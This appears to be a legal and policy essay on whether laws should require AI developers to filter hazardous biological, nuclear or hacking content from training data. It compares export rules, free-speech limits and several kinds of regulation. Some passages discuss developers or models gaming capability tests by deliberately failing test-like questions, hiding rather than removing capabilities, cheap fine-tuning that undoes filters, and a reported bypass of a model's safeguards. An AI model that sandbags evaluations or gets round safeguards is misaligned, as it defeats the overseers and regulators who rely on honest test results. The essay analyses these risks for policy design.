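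A developer that licenses technical data usually knows what it has. Suppose an American engine maker supplies controlled maintenance documents so that a developer can fine-tune an assistant for mechanics. Both companies have to control who sees the documents and where the developer stores them. The law allows the developer to use the documents under those controls, so it doesn't have to filter them out.

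Publishing the weights would be much riskier. If the model could recite the documents, the developer would struggle to argue that it had not exported them. The argument would be much stronger if the model had only become better at general engineering, but regulators have set no test for distinguishing the two cases. A developer planning an open-weight release would be safest leaving the documents out or getting a licence. This is the closest that existing export law comes to requiring a filter, and it covers a small amount of data rarely found by crawling the web.

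Filtering is hardest when a model combines public facts. Removing classified files would not help, because the source documents may all be public, and a filter might have to remove large amounts of ordinary physics or chemistry. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the legal duty would more naturally apply to releasing the model or its answers than to collecting any particular paper.

Export law gives a weaker basis for controlling such a model. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that individual outputs could count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Harvard Law Review replies that outputs that don't exist yet are only "potential access", which the Bureau has said is not a release. A developer that publishes the weights could also argue that everything in them is now published and therefore outside the EAR. No court has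 decided whether that argument works for technology that wasn't previously in any single public document.

### The model-weight rule and the 2026 order

The United States briefly had an export control on model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, added the weights of some advanced closed models to the export control list. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule excluded open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

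Whether a developer needed a licence to export model weights did not depend on the content of the training data. Exporting the weights of a sufficiently large closed model required a licence or an exception, even if the developer had removed every hazardous document. A developer that trained on unfiltered data and published the weights needed neither, because published technology was generally excluded. This is almost the reverse of what a filtering policy would aim for.

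The rule never took practical effect because in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditing agency, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, although many accounts date its repeal to the announcement. The Bureau formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that mainly concerns access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the entry for model weights is gone.

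On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including foreign employees in the United States, access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order followed a report that someone had bypassed safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

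Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order the first to treat a model itself as controlled technology. The order did not identify which controlled items the models were necessary for. It also treated remote use as an export, although the Bureau of Industry and Security had said in opinions since 2009 that using software on someone else's server is generally not an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

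The order concerned what the models could do and who could use them, and did not require Anthropic to remove anything from its training data. If the department used the same legal theory again, a developer might filter the training data of future models to avoid an order, but Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests filtering would be an unreliable way to limit hacking skills.

### The nuclear classifier

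Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, have partly solved the problem that outsiders can't see the classification rules. NNSA gave the company a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's engineers could use the list without seeing the most sensitive information, and they built a classifier from it that was about 96% accurate in early tests. By the time it announced the project in August 2025, Anthropic had begun running the classifier on conversations with Claude.

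This classifier checks conversations with a model rather than the model's training text, so it doesn't protect an open-weight model. But a government agency could help developers screen training text in the same way, by supplying criteria that reveal less than the secrets they protect.

A classifier would need to be much more accurate to screen training text. With a 4% error rate, it would misjudge 20 million documents in a corpus of 500 million. It would also need testing on real papers and reports, which look very different from a chat.

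A list of public documents that an official nuclear filter had removed could show outsiders which ones the government considers accurate, so the list might have to be secret. Auditors would then need clearance, and the developer could publish little about how the filter worked. A developer that trained on documents its filter had flagged would find it harder to claim later that it had no reason to believe they were dangerous.

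### Free-speech objections

If Congress required filtering, developers would probably challenge the law under the First Amendment, which limits government restrictions on speech but doesn't prevent a company from voluntarily filtering its own data.

Opponents of controls on AI models often cite the 1990s court cases over encryption. At the time, the US government required licences to export encryption software, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, helped challenge the rules. EFF argues that the cases established that "code is speech" and that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns. In *Bernstein*, the best known of the cases, a federal district court held that an academic's encryption code was protected speech.

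Mark and Scher read the encryption cases more narrowly. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write and discuss them. They don't think it protects the weights, which nobody reads and which serve as instructions to a machine. This distinction is reasonable, but people use the weights to produce language, and Mark and Scher accept that text a person creates with a model is probably protected. A court might not want to treat the weights so differently from that text.

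Courts have also upheld controls on software because of what it does. In *United States v. Alavi* (2008), an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software argued that code is speech, but a federal court let the charges stand. In 2015, another court declined to block controls on files for making guns. These decisions support restrictions on a dangerous model more than restrictions on training text, because a published paper is plainly speech, whatever the legal status of model weights.

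Supporters of a filtering law could reply that it would govern only what a company uses to train a model and would leave every paper online for people to read and discuss. Developers could answer with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing. They could also compare choosing training data to choosing what goes in an encyclopedia. No court has decided whether that comparison holds.

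A filtering law would also have to name subjects, such as enhancing pathogens, and courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech by subject. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think a carefully written rule on weapons information could pass. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. The comparison is imperfect because that ban covered work with particular groups, while a filtering law would affect a model meant for everyone.

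Preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest, so the harder question would be whether the law was narrow enough. A developer could argue that it was not, because filters also remove harmless documents and anyone can still find some of the hazardous ones. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* removed many more documents when no classifier checked its results, so a law that required only a blocklist would be harder to defend.

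A rule that stopped a developer from publishing an unfiltered model would also raise the problem of prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher describe the test for such a ban as a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" danger. The judge in the *Progressive* case thought a hydrogen bomb article met that test. A court would be much less likely to find that every model trained on open virology papers meets it.

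Licensing the release of models would be easier to defend than an outright ban. According to Mark and Scher, a scheme that licenses speech must generally provide clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, with the burden on the government to justify a refusal. A vague duty to remove "hazardous" text would not meet the requirement for clear standards, and classified criteria would make a refusal difficult for a developer to challenge in court.

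## Requiring filtering or limiting capabilities

A law that requires developers to filter hazardous data has to define what they must remove. Legislators could avoid writing that definition by limiting what the finished model can do, or by regulating how developers choose their safeguards. Scholars of regulation have studied the same choice in food, chemical and car plants, and their work helps show what a regulator would have to do under each kind of rule.

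### When each kind of rule works

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether they apply at the planning, acting or output stage of a company's work. For example, a government could require a meat plant to identify and control its own hazards (planning), install particular equipment (acting), or limit the bacteria in its products (output). The US Department of Agriculture adopted the planning approach in 1996, partly because inspectors could not detect microbes by looking at and smelling carcasses.

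| Kind of rule | Coglianese and Lazer's term | Stage | Works best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Technology-based | Acting | Companies work in similar ways and their methods change slowly |
| Outcome standard | Performance-based | Output | The regulator can measure the result at reasonable cost |
| Process rule | Management-based | Planning | Companies differ and the result is hard to measure |

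*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) classifies licensing as a form of prescriptive regulation, but a licence to publish a model could depend on a data filter, a test result or a written plan.

AI developers don't fit neatly into any row of the table. Many collect text from the same parts of the web, but their training methods change within months, and a protein model needs a very different filter than a chatbot does. Results are also hard to measure. Biological attacks are so rare that a regulator has to measure something else, such as how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warns that outcome standards can work poorly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance.

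Regulators can sometimes measure inputs instead of outputs. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of carbon dioxide, since a regulator can calculate a plant's emissions from its inputs without putting a detector on the chimney. A filtering rule relies on a similar link between a model's training data and its capabilities, but nobody knows how to calculate the capabilities from the data.

### A clause that prescribes filtering

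A prescriptive clause for biological risk might read:

> Before training a general-purpose model whose weights it intends to publish, a developer must remove all documents on the subjects in the authority's list of hazardous biology. The filter must miss no more than 5% of the authority's test documents. The developer must filter the data for every stage of training, and must let inspectors examine the filter, its logs, and samples of the data it removed and kept.

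The regulator needs a definition of hazardous biology and access to the pipeline, the software that turns raw data into a training corpus. Inspectors also have to confirm that the developer trained the model on the filtered corpus. The developer could record a digital fingerprint of each batch of data as training begins, for inspectors to check later. The clause covers every stage because hazardous text could return in synthetic data or in the specialist material that developers add late in training.

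This clause is attractive mainly because inspectors can enforce it without understanding the model. It also applies early enough for the developer to act. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, agree that specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but say that such rules become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. They recommend that requirements on training data stay "quite abstract for now", because the risks a dataset can pose are changing and poorly understood.

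That objection is stronger for a rule about every possible hazard than for a short list of biological subjects. Schuett and colleagues also wrote a year before *Deep Ignorance* was published. They say detailed rules might be preferable if adequate safety measures exist, people outside the leading companies can develop new measures about as well as those companies can, and legal certainty is a major goal. The second condition now looks closer to being met, since a nonprofit and a government institute produced the best public evidence on filtering open-weight models. But nobody has yet shown that filtering is adequate for the largest models.

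### A clause that limits capability

An outcome standard could leave the training data alone:

> A developer must not publish a model's weights if the model raises the success rate of people with basic laboratory training by more than 10 percentage points on the authority's harmless stand-in tasks, compared with people who have the same papers and a search engine. An approved evaluator must remove the model's refusals before testing it, and may spend up to $10,000 on further attacks, including the cost of gathering data.

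If a rule limits capabilities instead of requiring filtering, the regulator doesn't need to define hazardous documents, but it does need a good test, which is expensive. If 20% of people succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it, a trial needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Evaluators would often have to use question sets instead, which cost much less but are a weaker guide to real danger and easier to cheat on.

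Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes how manufacturers cheated on American diesel engine tests. In the 1990s, makers of truck engines programmed them to meet the limits at the speeds and torques used in the test but pollute more on the open road. Volkswagen used a similar trick for nearly seven years, and its cars emitted more than 40 times the permitted level in ordinary driving. The law already banned such "defeat devices", according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. A clause forbidding developers to cheat would therefore not be enough.

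An AI developer could train its model to fail questions that resemble the official ones, or filter out only the subjects that the test covers. Keeping the questions secret would help prevent both. Refusals can also distort the results, because a model that declines to answer can look like one that doesn't know. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. That avoids underestimating a model but could make a very cautious one look more capable than it is. The sample clause avoids the problem by having the evaluator remove the refusals first.

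Further training can also show whether a developer has prevented a capability or only hidden it. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities, and that a little more training restores a hidden one. A model trained to fail the test would therefore probably need much less training to pass it than a model that never learned the subject. Biological models may need an extra check, because *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* raises the possibility that they still hold dangerous knowledge internally after filtering.

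*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning. A rule requiring this test has to limit the amount of fine-tuning because, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

A limit on computing costs alone would do little. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter costs about $50, so $10,000 would pay for the attack 200 times. Gathering suitable text could cost far more, so the sample clause counts that cost toward the limit. A filtered model might pass if the evaluator had to assemble the data within the budget but fail if they started with a ready-made collection. The authority would have to decide which situation was more realistic for each hazard.

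Anthropic and OpenAI favour mandatory testing, which would let developers use methods that work better than filtering. Tse and colleagues say that limits on capabilities should be stricter for open-weight models.

The software industry association SIIA (2024) was more sceptical in its comments on the first draft of NIST's misuse guidance. It said methods for understanding and reducing misuse risk were in their infancy, and asked NIST to label practices without technical guidance "aspirational". It also warned that lawmakers might make voluntary practices compulsory, noting that Colorado's AI law already relied on NIST guidance. Testing has since improved, but there is still no agreed way to test how durable a filter is.

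### A clause that requires a justification

A process clause might read:

Before training a general-purpose model, a developer must assess how the model could help someone cause biological harm, choose measures suited to the planned release, and submit its reasons and evidence to the authority. The developer must carry out the measures, test the finished model against fine-tuning and against prompts that supply missing information, and update the submission before release. The authority may reject the submission within 60 days.

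The EU's Measure 5.1 works in roughly this way, although its formal decision comes later. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour this kind of rule because AI systems vary widely and change quickly. They doubt that one fixed design or performance test could suit general-purpose models, which have almost unlimited uses. Their argument is strongest for AI regulation as a whole. A rule about help with biological weapons has a much narrower target, and Coglianese and Crum accept that specific requirements can work alongside a process rule when the problem is well defined.

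American food safety rules require each plant to list the points in production where it can control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and record what it does when something goes wrong. Inspectors can read the records and take their own samples. Under a similar process, an AI developer's control points might include choosing data sources, generating synthetic data and publishing the model's weights.

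Requiring only a plan may achieve little. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that required companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to follow their plans, which also stayed confidential. The sample clause therefore requires developers to carry out their measures as well as plan them.

Process rules have worked in other industries. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses after governments introduced such rules. But food poisoning is common enough for companies and inspectors to learn from their mistakes. A developer with a bad plan for biological risk might see no sign of trouble for years, so test results have to provide most of the feedback.

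Much depends on the regulator's expertise. Schuett and colleagues argue that officials find it much easier to judge a company's safety practices than to write detailed rules, and can ask outside experts for help. They also suggest placing some regulators permanently in developers' offices. Their argument seems right in general, but a regulator that can't define hazardous biology will also struggle to tell when a developer has defined it too narrowly.

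Martino Lena sees a similar weakness in the EU's Code, which gives providers some freedom to decide what counts as an adequate justification. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where developers make judgement calls, so that it can compare their answers. The threshold at which a filter removes a document would be a good item for the list, because it determines whether the filter errs towards losing useful papers or keeping dangerous ones.

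### Two models under the three clauses

Suppose one company plans to publish a model with 400 billion parameters. The company's filter missed only 3% of the authority's test documents, but the model can still find papers with a search tool and work out why an experiment failed. In the trial, 45% of people succeed with its help, compared with 20% of those who have only the papers and a search engine. Another company plans to publish a model with 1 billion parameters and hasn't filtered its training data. This model was trained on plenty of virology but explains it badly, and only 21% of people succeed with it.

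Filtering may be ineffective, as Wallace and colleagues found in gpt-oss, or a small model may have little ability for a filter to remove. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein experiments, filtering had no statistically significant effect on predictions about mutations in models with 150 million parameters or fewer.

| Clause | Large filtered model | Small unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribes filtering | Allows release, wrongly | Blocks release, wrongly |
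| Limits capability | Blocks release, correctly | Allows release, correctly |
| Requires a justification | Depends on how closely the regulator examines the tests | Probably allows release, correctly |

The filtering clause misclassifies both models because compliance doesn't depend on what they can do. Lawmakers could exempt small models, but the large model would still comply.

The capability limit looks better in this example than it would in practice, because the example states in advance which model is dangerous, while a regulator would have only the test results. The large model might pass if the evaluator used a memory quiz and no search tool. The small model could fail a badly designed trial by simply repeating a full set of instructions that the evaluator had given it. To prevent this, the clause compares the small model with people who have the same papers. Results near the limit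 would also be uncertain. With 290 people in each group, a measured increase of 10 points could reflect a true increase of about 3 to 17.

Under the process clause, the large model's developer would probably lead with its impressive-sounding 3% miss rate, and an inexperienced regulator might approve the release on that basis. A better regulator would look at the tests in which the model had a search tool and reject the release. The small model's developer could explain in a few pages that its model gives almost no help, but a nervous official might still ask for a filter because other companies use one.

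### Combining the rules

A law could give developers that use an approved filter a presumption of compliance with the capability limit, and require others to prove compliance with tests. This would help small open-source teams that could run a standard filter but couldn't afford a trial with hundreds of people. It would also allow a small unfiltered model if its developer could show that the model gives too little help to exceed the limit.

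Under this presumption, however, the regulator would wrongly approve the large filtered model unless it could set the presumption aside. Lawmakers could let it do so whenever a credible test showed dangerous capability, but for models with open weights the test would have to come before release. They could also restrict the presumption to models similar in size to those on which researchers have tested filtering, which would exclude the 400-billion-parameter model because it is far larger.

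A duty to filter or explain would be more flexible. British listed companies have long followed their governance code on a similar "comply or explain" basis. For open-weight models, the clause might read:

> Before training a model whose weights it intends to publish, a developer must either commit to filtering for the authority's listed subjects or publish its reasons for not doing so and the measures it will use instead.

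This would make developers consider filtering while they could still do it, without forcing it on those with a good reason to refuse. The small model's developer could explain that its earlier models of that size gave novices no measurable help. A developer with a better method could describe it. The regulator could also compare explanations to see whether companies kept giving the same excuse.

Many developers would probably give vague explanations, as they have in their EU training-data summaries, so the regulator would need the power to reject explanations that give no evidence. Even then, the clause would not stop the large filtered model, because its developer did filter the data and would have nothing to explain.

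A capability test before release would fix that. The developer would decide before training whether to filter the data, and an evaluator would attack the finished model by fine-tuning it and giving it search tools. If the test was sound, both models in the example would get the right result. Filtering would improve a developer's chance of passing but would not guarantee it.

Schuett and four co-authors proposed a related combination of measures in their 2024 comments to the U.S. AI Safety Institute. They wanted developers of the most capable models to use capability thresholds and prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. They also suggested listing "data auditing" among the example safeguards. Their proposal would not have required filtering, but developers could have used an audit to see what was in the data before training a model on it.

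A combined rule could also become more specific over time. Schuett and colleagues expect AI regulation to move from broad principles to detailed rules as regulators gain experience, although American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and loosened them later. A regulator could begin with filter-or-explain for biology and collect the test results. If filtered models consistently resisted attack better at large scale, the regulator could accept fewer reasons for not filtering. For hacking, where the evidence for filtering is much weaker, the regulator would have to rely mainly on the capability test.

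## Objections to a legal duty to filter, and the replies

A filter-or-explain rule would let a developer decline to filter if it gave good reasons. An outright legal duty would not, so mistakes in drafting it would do more harm. Careful drafting can answer many of the objections to such a duty, but some of the answers conflict. For example, keeping a filter's details secret stops attackers from exploiting them but also stops citizens from checking them.

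### Where hazardous science begins

A legislator would first ask how to define unacceptable behaviour, and *Deep Ignorance* does not answer that question. O'Brien and colleagues say that attempts to define it usually leave grey areas that people can exploit. They set the problem aside and used an existing test as their target.

Their blocklist shows how much ordinary science overlaps with hazardous topics. A random sample of 100 of its 6,178 terms includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories commonly use to copy DNA. The researchers kept a term if papers on hazardous topics accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, so a term could stay on the list even if most of its occurrences came from general biology.

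A list of real hazards specific enough to enforce would create a different problem if it were public, because attackers would learn from it which papers to read. O'Brien and colleagues could be fairly open about their filter because its target was a harmless stand-in. Publishing a trained classifier could be worse, because anyone could run it over the open web and keep whatever it flagged.

However, the law only has to name the subjects to be filtered. The US government already publishes a list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins it regulates most strictly, without explaining how to misuse them. An agency could keep the details secret and still check a developer's filter. When Anthropic built its nuclear classifier, it wrote hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and sent the classifier's scores to the National Nuclear Security Administration. The agency confirmed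 that the scores matched the expected labels, without disclosing classified information or seeing real users' conversations.

The objection is therefore decisive against a law that bans "hazardous" text without defining it further, but much weaker against a law that covers a short list of subjects and is backed by an expert agency. The United States has such an agency for nuclear weapons, along with decades of classification rules, but would first have to build an equivalent system for biology.

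### How many harmless documents a filter removes

Hazardous documents are so rare that even an accurate filter removes mostly harmless ones. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 1 in 10,000 of them hazardous, and a filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would remove 95,000 hazardous documents and about 10 million harmless ones.

- Of the 100,000 hazardous documents, the filter removes 95,000 and misses 5,000.
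- Of the 999.9 million harmless documents, it removes about 10 million.

The filter removes about 105 harmless documents for every hazardous one.

Suppose a slower, more careful classifier rechecks the 10.1 million flagged documents and restores those it classifies as harmless. It correctly confirms 98% of the hazardous documents and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones as hazardous. It might well do worse, because the flagged documents are those that look most hazardous, so the table also shows an error rate of 20%. All figures are illustrative.

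| Filter | Hazardous documents removed | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Harmless removed per hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 95,000 | 5,000 | 10 million | 105 |
| With a second stage that wrongly confirms 2% | 93,100 | 6,900 | 200,000 | 2 |
| With a second stage that wrongly confirms 20% | 93,100 | 6,900 | 2 million | 21 |

The second check also makes human review more realistic. At five minutes per document, reviewing everything the first stage flagged would take about 840,000 hours, while reviewing what remains after the better second stage would take about 24,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 14 people.

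Ten million false alarms would be only 1% of the corpus, but most of them would be biology documents. If the corpus had 20 million harmless biology documents, the first stage alone could remove up to half of them, while the better two-stage filter would remove at most 1%.

Real filters face the same problem. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) criticises the *Deep Ignorance* filter for low precision, meaning that too few of the documents it flags are hazardous. In one test, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its precision in real use is probably much lower, because more than a third of the test documents were hazardous, far more than in any ordinary corpus.

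Adding the classifier as a second stage helped a great deal. In the main phase of pretraining, its most lenient setting cut the share of documents removed from 8.42% to 0.94%, or from about 35 million to about 4 million. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a model trained throughout on data that had passed a stricter two-stage filter.

| Filter used throughout training | Average score on biothreat tests | Average score on general tests |
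|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

The second stage reduced safety very little. The differences on general tests may be mostly noise, since there is no obvious reason why a filtered model should do better than an unfiltered one.

Over-removal is therefore a good argument against requiring a blocklist, but not against requiring a careful filter. The extra misses are harder to dismiss. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to keep a small model trained on English and Spanish stories from learning Spanish. Filtering lost much of its effect when they let even a small share of the Spanish text through. A law that punished over-removal too heavily would push developers towards filters that miss more hazardous data.

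### What medicine, security and safety research would lose

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested filters meant to remove medical knowledge from models, so poor medical answers were the goal. But the filtered models' answers often didn't make this lack of knowledge obvious. One model gave a fluent answer that linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease. A doctor or virologist using a filtered model could get similarly confident nonsense.

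Refusal training can reduce this problem, and it worked well on models trained with medical tokens hidden. Those models could still tell medicine from other subjects, but they were worse than an unfiltered model at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A model trained without most virology text might therefore learn to decline every virology question but struggle to decline only the dangerous ones.

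Removing bad data may also make a model harder to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. Before any correction, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic. But when the researchers steered against toxicity by adjusting internal activity while the models generated text, those trained on some 4chan text became less toxic than those trained on none.

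Li and colleagues think this is because a model that has seen enough toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so researchers can suppress it with less damage to the model's other abilities. The benefit held only up to a point, and they don't recommend a share of toxic text as high as 25%.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between tendencies and precise facts, which limits how far this finding applies. A model can be made polite without knowing how to enhance a virus. The finding is still a good reason to keep a legal duty narrow. A law against training on "harmful content" would cover abusive text as well as weapons knowledge, and filtering abusive text could backfire.

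In security work, it may be hard to filter out dangerous skills without losing useful ones, because defenders need to understand attacks. A filter strong enough to stop a model from finding exploitable flaws would probably also make it worse at helping a company fix them. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill after Moonshot's cuts, so a duty to make similar cuts might do defenders little harm, but only because it would remove little of the skill that attackers could use.

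A legal duty to filter could hinder safety research if it had no research exemption. Had such a duty covered models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, publishing the paper's unfiltered model would have been illegal, and other researchers need that model to measure what filtering changes.

Legislators could allow unfiltered models for vetted users. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a developer could add the dual-use material back to a filtered model fairly efficiently instead of training a second model from scratch. The paper describes this as still expensive for an attacker, but an attacker with the right documents would benefit from the same efficiency. Many university groups also can't afford to run vetted access. Filtering would therefore still hinder some legitimate virology, mainly for researchers who rely on open-weight models.

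### Whether a regulator could tell

A regulator would need to know what a developer removed, but the finished corpus contains only what the developer kept. Copyright enforcement faces a similar difficulty. The EU's AI Office can demand information without a complaint, so *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) understates its powers when it argues that the office can check whether a provider filtered its data only after someone reports an infringement. But a novelist who finds passages of their book in a chatbot's answers has a reason to complain, while nobody has a comparable reason, or an easy way to find out, when a developer leaves in a paper on virus transmission.

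A developer could also technically comply with the law by using a very weak filter. The two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 4.96% of documents from the data for the final phase of training with a cut-off of 0.0105 on the classifier's scale from 0 to 1, and 2.02% with a cut-off of 0.5. With either cut-off, a developer could truthfully say that it had used the same software to filter for hazardous biology. In the medical experiments, a small increase in the classifier's error rate made filtering significantly less effective.

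An inspector could expose a weak filter by planting documents and attacking the finished model, but the choice of inspector also matters. In 2025, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, commented on the second draft of NIST's misuse guidance. It urged developers not to rely only on their own experts, who have an interest in the outcome, and warned that vague documentation easily fails its purpose. Its comments were about managing misuse in general, but OpenAI's EU summaries are vague in the same way about filtering.

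A duty to filter would be almost worthless if a regulator enforced it through paperwork. Enforcing it through tests could work, but most of the benefit would then come from the tests, and an outcome standard could use the same tests without requiring a filter. The duty's main advantage over an outcome standard is that it makes a developer act while it can still change the corpus.

### Better methods and smaller developers

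A law that orders developers to remove hazardous text could prohibit methods that work better. Shilov and colleagues tested a method that confines unwanted knowledge to a small part of the model and then deletes that part. They used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. The model retained less biology than models trained on filtered data with the same level of other knowledge, though reaching that level took about 6% more computing power than ordinary training.

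The method resisted the researchers' attempts to restore the missing biology knowledge about as well as filtering did. Restoring it took 92 million tokens of further training, the same as after a strict filter that had also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Restoring it after a filter that removed only biology articles took 85 million.

Glarou and Jaggi's method, which made medical knowledge much harder to restore, also needs some of the removed text during training. A blanket ban on training with hazardous documents would forbid both methods. Neither has been proven on a large model, but a law passed now could still be in force when one is proven.

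Filtering may also become less effective as models improve. The researchers in the medical experiments labelled the data with models far more capable than the ones they were training. The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to label its data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that filtering would remain useful even if very capable models could get around it, because they would have to reason at length about the missing subject, which would give monitoring software more to detect. That helps a company that hosts its own model, but not one that publishes the weights.

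Fixed numerical thresholds also become outdated. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warns that restrictions tied to specific benchmarks or drawn too carelessly can miss important risks. For example, people make AI-generated child sexual abuse material with models that have far fewer than the 10 billion parameters the US government used to define dual-use models. The agency also says government would need to adapt its evaluation standards as practices and risks change.

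The objection is strong, but legislators could answer most of it by allowing any method that tests show to be at least as durable as filtering, and by making the duty expire after a few years unless they renew it.

A legal duty to filter would also burden small developers, because many of them train on datasets that someone else assembled. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report by the company Engineering, says that the dataset providers had already applied standard "quality and safety" filtering, such as removing duplicates, identifying languages and stripping out repeated web-page text like menus. The company then added its own copyright safeguards. None of these steps would remove a paper on enhancing a virus, so under a legal duty the company would have to build a hazard filter or find a provider that had one.

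The extra computing would be manageable. The most compute-intensive filter in *Deep Ignorance* added 0.83% to the computing needed for training, and about 70% of that was one-off work such as generating labelled examples and training the classifier. Developers who shared a filter could avoid repeating most of that work, but sharing it widely would give attackers the search tool described above.

A dataset provider or another trusted body could screen and certify data for small developers without giving them the classifier that detects hazardous material. The law would have to settle who is responsible when a certified dataset turns out to contain hazardous papers, because a small team can't recheck a billion documents. A reasonable rule would protect a developer that relied on the certificate in good faith, and exempt models too weak to give meaningful help with weapons.

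### Extension to political speech

If a law lists subjects that training data may not cover, a government could later add political ones. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that methods for making AI safe are also tools for censorship, and that governments could widen a legal definition of "harmful content", possibly in the name of national security. Filtering changes a model more deeply than the other methods they examine.

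Their evidence comes mostly from China, where the main filtering standard already focuses on political and social content. Citing the *Financial Times*, they report that Chinese companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and compiling keywords that violate socialist values. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. The effects can also spread abroad without a government order. Western models have given censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, because much of the available Chinese text had already passed through state censorship.

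Ball and Hackemann also consider the argument that such warnings exaggerate the risk. A government that wants to censor AI can simply ban the models it dislikes, and courts in liberal democracies can strike down abusive rules. They also judge filtering the hardest of the methods to misuse, because it takes a great deal of computing power and expertise. Changing a chatbot's hidden instructions takes almost none, so a censor in a hurry would probably start there.

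These replies work reasonably well for a country with independent courts and a narrow law, but they don't remove the risk. Courts protect people only where governments obey them, and a filtering duty would leave a future government with a list it could extend and inspectors already inside the companies. Censorship by filtering could also be harder to notice than a refusal. When a model declines to discuss a massacre, the user can tell that something is off limits, but a model that never learned about it might give a vague or false answer, as the filtered medical models did.

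Filtering is also better suited to this purpose than to changing people's opinions. It works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and that knowledge could be about a historical event as well as a laboratory technique. Ball and Hackemann note that simple keyword filters can remove specific facts or events more easily than abstract viewpoints.

They recommend more transparency, tests for suppressed information and competition between models, so that users can switch to another model. A filtering law could add stronger protections. The legislature could list in the statute the subjects that may be filtered, limit them to weapons capable of mass harm and require a new vote to add any others. Developers could publish how many documents they removed under each subject, so that a sudden increase would be visible.

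The confidential part of the list is the hardest to protect from misuse, because the public would see only broad categories such as "enhancing pathogens", and an official could add details that had little to do with them. Keeping the details from attackers is still worthwhile, so someone outside the agency, such as a judge or a legislative committee with security clearance, would have to read the full list and have the power to remove items.
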